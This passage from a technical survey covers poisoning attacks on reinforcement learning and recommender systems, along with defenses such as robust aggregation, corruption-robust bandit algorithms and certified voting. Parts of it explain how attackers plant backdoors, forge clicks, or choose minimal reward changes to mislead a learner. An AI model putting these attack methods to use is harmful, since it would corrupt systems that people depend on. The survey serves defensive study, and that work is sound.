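With ten vehicles, a candidate update needs at least six updates nearby, counting itself, so four hostile vehicles can't form a majority of their own. The researchers prove that if fewer than half the vehicles are hostile, and several technical assumptions hold, training approaches a policy that small changes would barely improve. The remaining error shrinks as each vehicle bases its updates on more trips. The proof doesn't establish a limit on how often the cars crash, because a policy that small changes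 can't improve may still be bad.

The experiments used a simulator based on drone recordings of a motorway in Baltimore. The learned policy controlled the three middle cars in a line of five and had to avoid a collision when the leading car braked. Ten learners, two of them hostile, trained it together. The table shows how often the policy avoided a collision under three of the attacks.

| Attack | Mean | Median | SecApp |
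|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Large random updates | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful updates kept close to honest ones | 10.3% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Updates designed to defeat the server's method | 14.5% | 11.5% | 100% |

Taking the median failed against four of the eight main attacks, while SecApp withstood all of them. SecApp avoided every collision when 40% of the vehicles were hostile, but its performance dropped sharply once hostile vehicles were the majority. In a separate test, hostile vehicles used false observations and rewards to plant backdoors. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time when the server took the mean, but less than 4% of the time against SecApp.

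The perfect scores depend on the settings. With λ at 10, SecApp avoided every collision, but with λ at 100 its score fell to 22.5% against the harmful updates that stayed close to honest ones. An overly strict filter also caused failures, because it threw out honest updates. An engineer would have to choose these settings before knowing which attack to expect.

Pooling has a benefit, since a policy trained alone avoided collisions only 89.5% of the time. But when two vehicles were hostile and the server averaged the updates, pooling did far worse than training alone. Every car that downloaded the shared policy would be at risk, including those that had sent only honest updates.

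A developer who tested the policy before release would easily notice that it crashed in most emergencies. A well-hidden backdoor might pass the same tests, and pooled learning would make the backdoor harder to investigate because the recordings behind a suspicious update never leave the car that sent it. For now, this risk applies to a proposed training method, since Waymo and the other developers described earlier train their policies centrally.

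## Learning methods that tolerate false rewards

SecApp protects a shared policy by throwing out suspicious updates. Engineers can also change how a system learns so that false rewards do only limited harm, even if no filter catches them. Researchers have proved limits on this harm for several simple kinds of learner, measuring it as regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy.

### How the loss grows with the tampering

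Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the usual way of measuring an attack on a bandit learner. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot keeps making searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. In each round, they take the largest change the attacker makes to any action's reward, then add these changes up over all T rounds:

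$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left|\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)\right|$$

Here *r* is the true reward and *r̃* is the false reward the attacker replaces it with. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each round adds at most 1 to C.

The best guarantees have the form

$$\text{regret} \le \text{order } \sqrt{T} + C$$

The √T is the reward lost while learning when nobody interferes and the actions are hard to tell apart. "Order" means the formula omits constants and slowly growing factors such as log T.

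No learner can avoid the second term. Lykouris and his co-authors prove this with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. For the first C rounds, the attacker makes them look identical. The learner can only guess, so it picks the worthless action about half the time and loses about C/2 in reward.

Suppose a learner makes a million choices and the attacker changes the reward by the maximum amount for 1% of them. Ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and C is 10,000, so the attack accounts for most of the loss. The table keeps the share of false rewards at 1% and varies the length of the run.

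| Rounds (T) | √T | C | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0110 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0101 |

The loss per round never falls below 0.01. If the attacker stopped after 10,000 false rewards, the loss per round would fall to 0.0002 by round 100 million. These methods therefore let a system recover from an attack that ends, but not from one that continues at the same rate.

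### An algorithm that gives bad actions another chance

Many ordinary learning algorithms fail because they rule out actions based on early rewards. One standard method tries all the actions in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker who falsifies roughly the first log T rewards in a run of T rounds can get the best action dropped.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme's solution runs several copies of this method side by side. The learner uses the first copy most often and each later copy about half as often as the one before. If the total amount of tampering, C, is 1,000, a copy used once in 1,000 rounds encounters only about one unit of it. That copy learns slowly but reliably and can overrule the faster ones. The drawback is that the guaranteed upper limit on loss is roughly the ordinary loss multiplied by C.

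Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm is called BARBAR, which stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse" ("arms" are actions). It divides the run into epochs and keeps an estimate of each action's gap, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best action's. All the estimates start at 1. In each epoch, BARBAR does the following:

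1. It plans to play each action λ/gap² times, where λ is a constant. In every round it picks an action at random, in proportion to these planned numbers.
2. At the end of the epoch, it averages each action's rewards from that epoch alone.
3. It subtracts a sixteenth of the old gap from each average, to allow for chance, and takes the highest result as its benchmark.
4. An action's new gap is the benchmark minus the action's average. If this is less than 1/2 after the first epoch, 1/4 after the second, 1/8 after the third and so on, BARBAR uses that minimum instead.

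In this example, action A has a true average reward of 0.8, B has a true average reward of 0.3, and λ is 100. Throughout the first epoch, the attacker makes A's reward appear to be 0 and B's appear to be 1, then stops. The table shows the expected numbers of plays.

| Epoch | Average seen for A | Average seen for B | Plays of A | Plays of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attack) | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
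| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 114 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1,600 | 513 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6,400 | 426 |

A learner that permanently drops options that look worse would probably have dropped A after the first epoch and lost 0.5 in reward in every later round. BARBAR still plays A 114 times in the second epoch, which is enough to show that A is better. Over the four epochs, it plays B only about 58 more times than it would have without the attack, which lowers its total reward by about 29.

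Repeating the attack takes more and more tampering. The tampering in an epoch can shift an average by at most about twice its total size divided by the number of rounds in the epoch. The attack in the example changed the rewards by a total of about 190, which could move an average by no more than 0.06 in the fourth epoch, which has more than 6,800 rounds. BARBAR also discards the rewards from earlier epochs, so the effects of past tampering do not accumulate.

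Gupta and colleagues prove that BARBAR's regret is at most of order KC, where K is the number of actions, plus roughly the regret an ordinary learner would have without an attack. BARBAR doesn't need C as an input. However, the proof uses a large λ, about 10,600 for two advertisements, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure. With that λ and click rates of 10% and 8%, BARBAR would still be showing the two advertisements equally often at the end. An engineer would probably choose a much smaller λ and give up the formal guarantee.

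The proof also assumes that the attacker fixes each round's changes before BARBAR picks an action. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. Their attacker sees each choice first and changes the reward to 0 unless the learner picked the target action. Any learner whose normal loss grows only as fast as a power of log T, as BARBAR's does, then chooses the target for a fixed share of the run. On average, the attacker's total change grows as slowly as the learner's normal loss.

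This attack works on clicks, whereas the bandit attacks described earlier could need rewards far below zero. It requires erasing other people's clicks, which fake users can't do but an insider with access to the click log could.

### From single choices to whole journeys

In a full decision process, a learner has to reach a state before it can test an action there. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) prove in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* that the simplest extension of the bandit methods, choosing uniformly at random among the actions not yet ruled out, can take time that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, if only one sequence of 20 left or right turns leads to a junction, a learner that turns at random will reach it about once in a million attempts.

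Most reinforcement learning methods are optimistic: they try whatever might still turn out well, which attackers can easily exploit. Lykouris and Simchowitz's team combined optimism with action elimination, which discards actions that appear worse, and had slower, more robust learners supervise faster ones. Theirs was the first guarantee for learners that see only the results of their own actions while an attacker changes both the rewards and where actions lead. Its weakness is that the bound multiplies the ordinary loss by C, the number of corrupted episodes, and adds a term that grows with C².

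*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieves a bound of the form √T + C without knowing C, the amount of tampering, in advance. Its method runs several learners, each of which assumes a different amount of tampering, and picks one at random in each round. A learner that assumes too much tampering is slow, while one that assumes too little may be misled. The method compares their results to do nearly as well as the most suitable learner.

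The form of the bound makes a large difference. The table shows four bounds from Wei and colleagues' comparison, calculated for a million episodes (T) and a C of 10,000, with all other factors left out. Rewards are scaled so that the learner can lose at most 1 per episode, or a million in total.

| Form of the bound | Guaranteed maximum loss |
|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² (the 2019 method) | 110 million, so no guarantee |
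| √T + C^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 216,000 |
| √((1 + C)T) | 100,000 |
| √T + C (Wei and colleagues) | 11,000 |

According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), the best possible bound still has this additive form, with one term for corrupted rewards and another for corrupted transitions. These guarantees apply even in environments that count as easy to poison under the structural test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues.

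*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a smaller term, of order √(UC), when one action is clearly best. Here U is roughly the loss without tampering. If U is 1,000 and C is 10,000, the term is about 3,200. Bounds of this kind do not contradict the lower limit, because they normally count altered rewards as if they were real. For a company that wants satisfied customers, bounds that count only true rewards are more relevant.

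The figures in the table also leave out the size of the problem. The guarantee for one of the learners that Wei and colleagues build on multiplies the assumed C by the number of states and the number of actions. With just 100 states and 10 actions, a C of 10,000 becomes 10 million, which is ten times the largest possible loss.

### When actions share features

Real systems have too many states for a table, so theorists also study learners that estimate a weight for each of *d* features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives the strongest recent result for choices of this kind. Its attacker sees both the learner's choice and the true reward before deciding what to change, and the true rewards may also vary from round to round.

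Algorithms that learn from such changing rewards usually give extra weight to rewards from actions they rarely choose. If an algorithm picks an action 1% of the time, it multiplies that action's reward by 100 so that its estimate is right on average. An attacker who sees which action the algorithm chose can wait for those rounds to falsify rewards, each of which then counts 100 times. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids this by limiting how far any single reward can move the estimates.

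With K actions, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$$

For 10 features, 1,000 actions, a million rounds and a C of 10,000, the first term is about 8,300 and the second is 100,000. Changing 1% of the rewards could therefore reduce the learner's total reward by a tenth of the maximum possible. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, since earlier researchers had proved that a loss of order dC is unavoidable against an attacker who sees the learner's choice before changing the reward. Di and Gu improve the first term, which matters most when there is little or no attack.

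Their algorithm needs to know C in advance. When the range of actions is unlimited, they cover it with a fine grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features. They leave an efficient version as an open problem.

Some other guarantees don't require knowing C, but they assume a weaker attacker, who acts before the learner chooses. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves such a guarantee for cases where the available actions change over time, such as when different visitors arrive at a website. Its corruption term is d^1.5 × C, compared with d⁴ × C in an earlier and more general result. With 10 features (d = 10), C is multiplied by about 32 instead of 10,000.

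*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) covers ranked lists, where a user reads from the top and clicks the first appealing item. One false click can do more harm here than in the simplest bandit, because a click on the fifth item also counts as a rejection of the four above it.

### Stored data and people's preferences

A learner that works from stored data can't try a doubtful action again to see whether the records are right. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, consider an attacker who sees the whole dataset and replaces a share ε of the recorded episodes with anything they like. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order

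$$H^3\sqrt{s\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode, *s* is the number of features that really matter, and κ is larger when the honest records cover the best policy poorly. More data reduces the ordinary error but not this one. An earlier bound used the total number of features instead of *s*. With 10,000 features of which 25 matter, the new bound is 20 times smaller.

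Even so, the guarantee is weak. If each episode has 10 steps, *s* and κ are both 1, and 1% of the records are false, the policy could fall short by 100, ignoring constants, although the total reward per episode is at most 10. With these values, the bound becomes useful only when fewer than one record in 10,000 is false. It also relies on a calculation that is impractical for large problems, and the practical alternative has larger errors.

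Another approach is to give stored records different weights. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does this for learners that imitate recorded behaviour and reports better results than several standard offline methods on simulated control tasks with poisoned data.

For human judgements, the most informative result concerns groups of raters. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that shows M sources a comparison in each of K episodes. The sources may be people or automated judges. In driving, for example, they could be passengers and safety engineers who care about different things. Each source's probability of preferring one option may differ from the ideal, but the differences add up to at most ω over the whole run. The best possible regret is then of order

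$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

With 10,000 episodes, 25 raters and an average bias of one percentage point, the first term is 20 and ω is 100. Hiring 75 more raters reduces the first term to 10 but leaves ω at 100, because in the worst case all the raters share the same bias. Shi and colleagues also give an example in which a learner that treats the labels as unbiased loses on the order of ω√K. Here that would be 10,000, which is as bad as learning nothing.

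Their method weights each comparison by how much an imperfect label could distort the learner's estimates. It applies to learners that keep collecting comparisons. For stored comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that earlier robust methods had mostly dealt with random mistakes, so they designed a defence against deliberately flipped labels.

### Why clicks are hard to clean

Using the median of a set of measurements instead of the mean can remove much of the effect of tampering. Suppose a car's distance readings scatter around 30 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an attacker makes 1% of them 1,000 metres too long. The mean rises to 40 metres, but the median rises by only about a centimetre. If 10% of the readings were false, the median would still rise by only 14 centimetres.

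*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) looks for the action with the highest median reward because false rewards can shift the median only by an amount of order ε, the small fraction of rewards that are false. If those rewards can take any value, they can make the true mean impossible to recover. The median does not protect against an attacker who adds 10 metres to every reading, which shifts the median by the full 10 metres.

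A robust average can't filter out false clicks by looking for extreme values. Every click is recorded as a 1, whether it comes from a customer or a bot. The median also can't be used to distinguish an advertisement with a 10% click rate from one with an 8% click rate, because most views of either one get no click and the median is 0 for both.

Discarding the highest and lowest 5% of the values before averaging doesn't help either. It lowers a click rate of 10% to 5.6% and one of 8% to 3.3%, mostly by removing genuine clicks. The trimmed average still depends only on the share of views with a click, so if false clicks put an advertisement ahead in the ordinary average, it can't be behind in the trimmed one.

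An operator could split the views into batches and take the median of the batches' click rates. That would work if the false clicks all arrived in a few batches, but an attacker can spread them across all the batches.

These failures reflect a general limit. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), no method can distinguish two sources of data if they differ by at most ε/(1 − ε) and an attacker controls a share ε of the data. For clicks, the difference is simply the gap between the two click rates. Suppose the true rates are *p* for advertisement A and *q* for B, with A better. The attacker fills a share ε of A's records with views that have no click, and the same share of B's records with clicks. The two observed rates are equal when

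$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon, \quad\text{or}\quad p - q = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If 2% of each advertisement's records are false, an attacker can hide which of two advertisements is better when their true click rates differ by up to 2.04 percentage points. Suppose the true rates are 10% for A and 8% for B. By adding false non-clicks to A's records and false clicks to B's, the attacker can change the observed rates to 9.80% and 9.84%. The records could look practically the same if B were better and the attacker favoured A. Anyone who sees only these records can't tell which advertisement is better, even with a billion more views at the same level of tampering.

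The limit applies when an operator has only the clicks to go on. An operator who also knows how old each account is, or when it clicked, may be able to separate some of the false clicks from the true ones, but only until attackers learn to imitate these clues.

### Paying for a few rewards that are certainly true

Rangi and colleagues get around the limit by letting the learner obtain some verified rewards that the attacker can't alter, perhaps through a secure connection or an audit. In their simplest method, the learner experiments using only verified rewards until it is almost certain which action is best. It then always chooses that action and ignores all further rewards, so falsifying them has no effect.

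For each inferior action, the number of checks this takes is of order

$$\frac{\log T}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Ignoring constants, this comes to about 1,400 checks in a million rounds for a gap of 0.1, and about 35,000 for a gap of 0.02, such as that between click rates of 10% and 8%. Rangi and colleagues prove that no method can restore normal performance against every attack with substantially fewer than log T checks. The method also relies on the best action staying the same, so a news site whose readers' interests change every day would have to keep making new checks.

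They also study an operator who can afford only a fixed number of checks, B. Their method is a version of BARBAR that first collects verified rewards for each action. If an action's average in a later epoch is too far from its verified average, the method pulls it back to the edge of an allowed range. Against an attacker who has to act before seeing the learner's choice, the main part of the loss is at most of order

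$$\min\left(C,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt{B}}\right)$$

With a million rounds (T) and 10,000 checks (B), T/√B is 10,000. If 1% of the rewards are false, C is also 10,000, so checking doesn't improve the guarantee. If 20% are false, checking lowers the guaranteed maximum from 200,000 to 10,000. Checking therefore helps most against heavy attacks. Halving the maximum to 5,000 would take four times as many checks.

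Checks also cost money. If one check costs as much as the largest reward available in a round, then against an unlimited attacker the lost reward and the cost of checks can add up to at least order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. The log T figure is much smaller because it assumes a fixed gap between the actions. The T^(2/3) limit covers the hardest cases, where the gap is so small that finding the better action takes a great many checks.

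All of this assumes that a check reveals the true reward. An independent instrument can do so when the reward depends on, for example, the distance between two cars. An audit may show that a click came from a real person, but not whether someone paid them to click. When raters disagree about a joke, there may be no true answer. Rangi and colleagues left full decision processes to future work, along with checks that reveal only whether someone altered a reward.

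### What the guarantees leave out

A bound that depends on C is reassuring only if C stays small, and nothing about a public website keeps C small. At the price Investigace.cz paid for likes on its cat video, 10,000 false likes would cost less than 30 euros.

Some methods require the operator to supply the value of C, which only the attacker knows. If the operator's estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, some methods lose reward even without an attack. Rangi and colleagues report that when C was unknown, the regret bound for one robust bandit learner gained a term of order C² against an attacker who sees the learner's choices. Over a million rounds, that bound becomes useless once C reaches about 1,000, or 0.1% of the rounds.

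The theorems also cover methods that use tables, weighted sums of features or a few more general mathematical models. None of the theorems described here covers a large neural network that learns to drive from camera images.

For driving, an even bigger problem is that regret is a total over all trips, so a policy can cause crashes and still meet the guarantee. Suppose a trip scores 1 if the car arrives safely and 0 if it crashes, and a poisoned policy crashes once in 10,000 trips. Over a million trips it crashes 100 times, so the regret is 100, well below the √T of 1,000 that the guarantee allows even without an attacker. A bound on the whole run also doesn't certify the particular policy that a developer installs at the end of training, which requires a different kind of proof.

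Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure performance by the average over the worst share α of outcomes instead of the overall average. Their learner compares each episode, such as a trip, with a fixed reference, while an attacker flips up to C of the labels. A label can do the most damage when the learner knows little about what is being compared, so the method gives such comparisons less weight, which it sets before seeing the label. In simulations with four kinds of attack, this consistently reduced the loss compared with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally.

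A smaller α makes the measure more sensitive to rare crashes, but it also means that fewer false labels can make the guarantee worthless. In the driving example, the worst 1% of trips are 10,000 trips with 100 crashes, so their average score is still 0.99. The measure falls to 0 only when α is 0.01%, so that it covers just the 100 trips that crashed. But the part of Ni and Lai's bound that comes from the attack grows in proportion to C/α, so at 0.01% each flipped label counts 10,000 times as much as it does in a bound on the average.

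## Proofs that a trained system resists a given amount of poisoning

An engineer computes a certificate for one trained system after training, whereas theorists prove a regret bound for a learning method before anyone has used it. A certificate for a self-driving car might guarantee that the system would still brake in a particular situation if an attacker had tampered with any eight of its training records.

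The engineer can use such a certificate without having clean data. If at most eight of the records are poisoned, the clean dataset is within eight changes of the one the engineer has, so a system trained on clean data would have braked too. This proves that the poisoning didn't change that decision, but not that braking was right. If most of the honest records lead the system to the wrong action, the certificate only shows that it would take that action with or without the poisoning.

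### Splitting the data and taking a vote

One way to get a certificate is to split the training records into separate parts, train one policy on each part, and let the policies vote on every action. A poisoned record can then affect only the policy trained on its part.

Suppose 50 policies vote 34 to 16 for braking over accelerating. In the worst case, each poisoned record switches one vote. After eight switches, braking still wins 26 to 24. A ninth produces a 25 to 25 tie, and the outcome then depends on the tie-breaking rule. The certificate for this decision is therefore eight records.

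The argument holds whatever the poisoned records contain, even if a single record completely controls the policy trained on it. But the number of policies limits the certificate. Even if all 50 policies agree, it can't exceed 24 records, however large the dataset is.

Engineers calculate each record's part from the record's own contents, so inserting a record doesn't move the others. If they assigned records to parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one at the start would move every later record to a different part.

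### Certificates for games and simulated driving

In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended this method from image classification to offline reinforcement learning. Each record is a whole trajectory, such as one game or one drive. They tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway (crossing a busy road) and Breakout (hitting a ball with a paddle), and on a driving simulator called Highway. The table gives results for DQN, a standard deep learning version of Q-learning. Its last two columns show how many trajectories an attacker could add or remove without changing the chosen action, averaged over all steps.

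| Environment | Score of one ordinary policy | Score of 50 policies voting | Changes tolerated with 30 policies | Changes tolerated with 50 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

Voting did not measurably reduce performance in the driving task. The drop in Breakout looks large, but some of it may be chance, because the ordinary policy's scores varied so much between runs.

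Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. The Highway policy could therefore withstand only three replaced drives on average. An attacker who changed only the rewards would do less damage per drive, because COPA assigns trajectories to parts by their states. The altered drive would stay in its part and could change only one vote.

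The average also hides the weakest moments. Wu and colleagues give the example of the ball approaching the paddle in Breakout, when one wrong move loses the ball. They tried to strengthen the system at such moments by adding up the votes from the last few steps. This helped slightly in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep walking. In Highway, adding up votes over four steps cut the score from 29.1 to 13.4, because a car in traffic has to change its action quickly.

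COPA can also certify a minimum total reward. For a given number of poisoned trajectories, it finds the actions the attacker could force at each step, follows every resulting path and takes the lowest total. This works only if the same action always has the same result, which is not true of real traffic. The number of paths also grows so fast that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

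### Adding noise during training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) avoids these restrictions by using differential privacy, a technique that stops a trained model from revealing individual records. At every training step, the method caps how far any one record can move the policy, then adds random noise. Poisoning a few records can then only slightly change the probability that training produces any particular policy.

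If *J* is the expected total reward after training on clean data, the expected reward after poisoning is at least

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J - b\,\delta)$$

where *b* is the largest possible total reward, δ is a small allowance for unlikely events, and ε grows with the number of poisoned records. When ε reaches 0.69 and δ is negligible, the guarantee is half the clean reward. The results below use a tighter version of this bound.

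To certify single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and choose each action by vote. These certificates hold with a probability of at least 99.9%, whereas COPA's certificates for single actions are certain. The table compares the two methods, again using DQN. The scores differ from those in the previous table because the datasets and test conditions were different.

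| Training method | Freeway: score | Freeway: trajectories tolerated | Breakout: score | Breakout: trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | – | 385 | – |
| COPA, 50 policies | 16.4 | 10.1 | 326 | 6.6 |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 367 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 321 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268 | 16.9 |

With medium noise, the system scored about the same as with COPA and tolerated nearly six times as many poisoned trajectories in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. Both methods lowered the ordinary score by about a sixth. High noise can reduce scores far more with other algorithms. With one called C51, it cut the Breakout score from 389 to 103.

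Liu and colleagues also certify the total reward. In Freeway, they guarantee at least half the clean reward when up to 7.17% of the trajectories are poisoned, and they give COPA's figure as 0.008%. The new percentage is about 900 times higher, but the number of poisoned trajectories is only about seven times higher, because 7.17% is about 70 of 976 trajectories and 0.008% is about 10 of the 121,892 in COPA's dataset. Unlike COPA's, the new certificate covers whole games and allows for chance events. It also works for continuous actions. In Half-Cheetah, the running robot, the three noise levels lowered the score from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4.

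An engineer has to decide which kind of tampering to certify against. Someone who corrupts data collection can spoil whole trajectories, while someone who edits a finished dataset can change single steps in many trajectories. With medium noise, a system trained on Freeway tolerated about 59 spoiled trajectories, each with roughly 2,000 steps, but only about 146 edited steps. An attacker who changed one reward in each of 100 trajectories would exceed the trajectory limit but not the step limit.

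### How much of a recommendation list fake users can change

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the first proven guarantees for recommenders attacked by fake users. The method trains many recommenders, each on a random sample of users. Each recommender suggests one item to every person in its sample, and each person's final list contains the ten items suggested to them most often. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none, so the attack doesn't affect the recommenders trained on those samples.

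For each person, PORE calculates a number *r* such that at least *r* of the ten items will stay on the list, whatever the fake users rate. It can also calculate how many items the person is known to like are guaranteed to appear. The calculation starts from clean data, and there is a 99.9% probability that all the guarantees are correct.

Without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as ordinary recommenders. On a film dataset with 6,040 users, 26.3% of its suggestions were films from the ratings held back for testing, compared with 27.0% for the same algorithm trained normally. With a second algorithm, PORE reached 36.3%, compared with 32.4% for normal training.

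PORE can guarantee resistance to only a small number of fake users. Suppose every recommender trained on a clean sample containing a particular user suggests the same film to them. To push that film off a list of ten, the attacker has to get ten other films suggested at least as often, which takes about ten contaminated samples for every clean one. With 6,040 users and samples of 500 users each, PORE's main theorem can no longer rule this out once there are 28 fake users, or less than 0.5% of the total. Real recommenders disagree, so the guarantee fails with even fewer fake users. Smaller samples would contain fewer fake users, but each recommender would have less data to learn from.

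PORE was still a clear advance. When Jia and colleagues adapted an earlier certificate for classifiers, which treats each item separately, its guarantee fell to zero with a single fake user on a dataset of 10 million ratings. PORE does better because its guarantee reflects that the attacker has to divide the false suggestions among several items.

For someone worried about elections or product fraud, the larger weakness is that PORE doesn't limit how widely an attacker can promote a chosen item. Even if nine of the ten items on everyone's list are safe, the attacker's item could take the tenth place on every list. Jia and colleagues leave proving a limit on such targeted attacks to future work.

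Later research has assumed more realistic attackers. PORE allows for fake users who rate every film in the catalogue, which would be easy to spot. In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) assume that each fake user can interact with only a limited number of items, and they randomly delete both users and interactions before each vote. They report stronger guarantees than an earlier method designed for recommenders. They also tested the method on classifying the members of a network. After an attacker added ten fake members with up to five links each, their best version guaranteed correct answers for 55% of members, while two older methods guaranteed none.

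*Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) does limit how much a seller can promote a new item with a misleading cover or title, but it doesn't address fake users. In one setting, it certified that such an attack could gain at most 7.5 points, and the strongest attack the researchers found gained 5.4. The defence kept the quality of the top ten recommendations within 4% of the undefended system's.

### Working backwards from the cheapest attack

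All these certificates apply only when the attacker can poison a limited number of records. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead allows the attacker to change every reward by any amount. But it assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change, measured by the sum of squared changes, that lets their target policy beat every other policy by a margin they choose.

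Suppose a learner makes a single choice between actions A and B, with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.2. An attacker wants B to win by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this is to lower A's reward by 0.45 and raise B's by 0.45, so the learner receives 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B.

A defender who knows the margin notices that A's observed reward is exactly 0.1 below B's, as it would be after such an attack. The true rewards could then be 0.55 + *x* for A and 0.65 − *x* for B, where *x* is zero or more. Choosing B is risky because its true reward could be very low, while choosing A guarantees at least 0.55. Choosing each half the time guarantees an average of 0.60, because *x* cancels out. The defender therefore gets 0.60 instead of the 0.20 that the attacker intended, though still less than the 1.0 available from A.

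In a full decision process, the defence finds every policy that differs from the target policy in a single action and scores lower by exactly the margin. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case score across all possible true rewards that fit this pattern. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards, which the defender can calculate. With a standard solver, the calculation is fast for small problems.

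A defender who doesn't know the exact margin can instead assume an upper limit on it. But if the attacker's margin is above that limit, the defence fails completely and chooses the target policy. In the example, a defender who assumes a margin of at most 0.1 would see B ahead by 0.3 and conclude that nobody had tampered with the rewards. The attacker has to change each reward by 0.55 to create that lead, compared with 0.45 for a lead of 0.1, so 22% more tampering defeats the defence.

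Setting a very high limit lowers the defender's reward when there is no attack. If B is truly worth 0.65 and A −0.5, an overcautious defender would split its choices evenly between them and average only 0.075.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on a navigation problem with 9 states and a grid with 18. In the navigation problem, the best policy scored 0.45 and the attacker's policy −0.26. The defence clearly improved on the attacker's policy in both problems if the assumed limit was high enough. Adding random noise to the poisoned rewards, which an attacker could do deliberately, weakened the defence because actions that had been exactly on the margin no longer were.

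The defence is suited to attacks by an insider who edits a small table of rewards and wants to change as little as possible. It is poorly suited to attacks by fake users, who can't adjust rewards precisely and have no reason to minimise the sum of squared changes. It also requires knowing how actions lead from one state to another, which is unrealistic for a car that drives from camera images.

### Bought accounts, extra training and new data

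The largest fake network that TikTok reported in Romania had 27,217 accounts. To certify a decision against that many accounts with a simple vote, an operator would need at least 54,435 policies that all agreed. The operator would also have to put all of an account's activity into the same part of the training data, because otherwise one busy account could contaminate every part.

COPA trained each of its 50 policies for as long as an ordinary one, so training took about 50 times as much computation. Voting also slowed the system down. With the most elaborate voting method, playing up to 1,000 steps of Freeway took 79 seconds instead of 2.5. PORE trained 100,000 recommenders in most of its tests, but only 1,000 on the largest dataset. These were simple models, and training even 50 copies of a system like OneRec would be very expensive.

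A recent result may reduce the number of models needed. Ordinary voting certificates assume that one bad record can switch a model's vote, but most models are harder to change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how much poisoning each model can withstand. If ten models agree and each takes 20 flipped labels to change, an attacker needs 100 flips to produce a tie, rather than the five that an ordinary certificate would assume. In some tests, ten models certified in this way had stronger guarantees than 1,000 certified in the ordinary way. So far, the method works for classifiers trained on flipped labels, using an idealised kind of neural network, but not for policies trained on false rewards.

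Splitting the data also hurts most in rare situations. If only 20 of a company's recorded drives include a child running into the road, at least 30 of 50 policies will be trained without an example. Their votes may be scattered, leaving a small lead and a weak certificate in a situation where a mistake could kill someone.

A certificate applies only to the data and policies that the engineer checked. If an attacker adds five poisoned records before each weekly update, a decision certified against eight is no longer guaranteed after the second week, unless the lead has grown. The engineer has to recalculate the certificate after every update and count all the poisoned records since the beginning, not just the latest.

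*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition and vote to linked records, but the proof still requires each poisoned item to affect only one part of the data. Systems that learn from the results of their own choices can violate this requirement. On a video service, for example, false clicks also affect which videos real people can click, so the honest records in every part may change too. A single fake account could in principle influence every vote, so counting fake accounts no longer gives a valid certificate.

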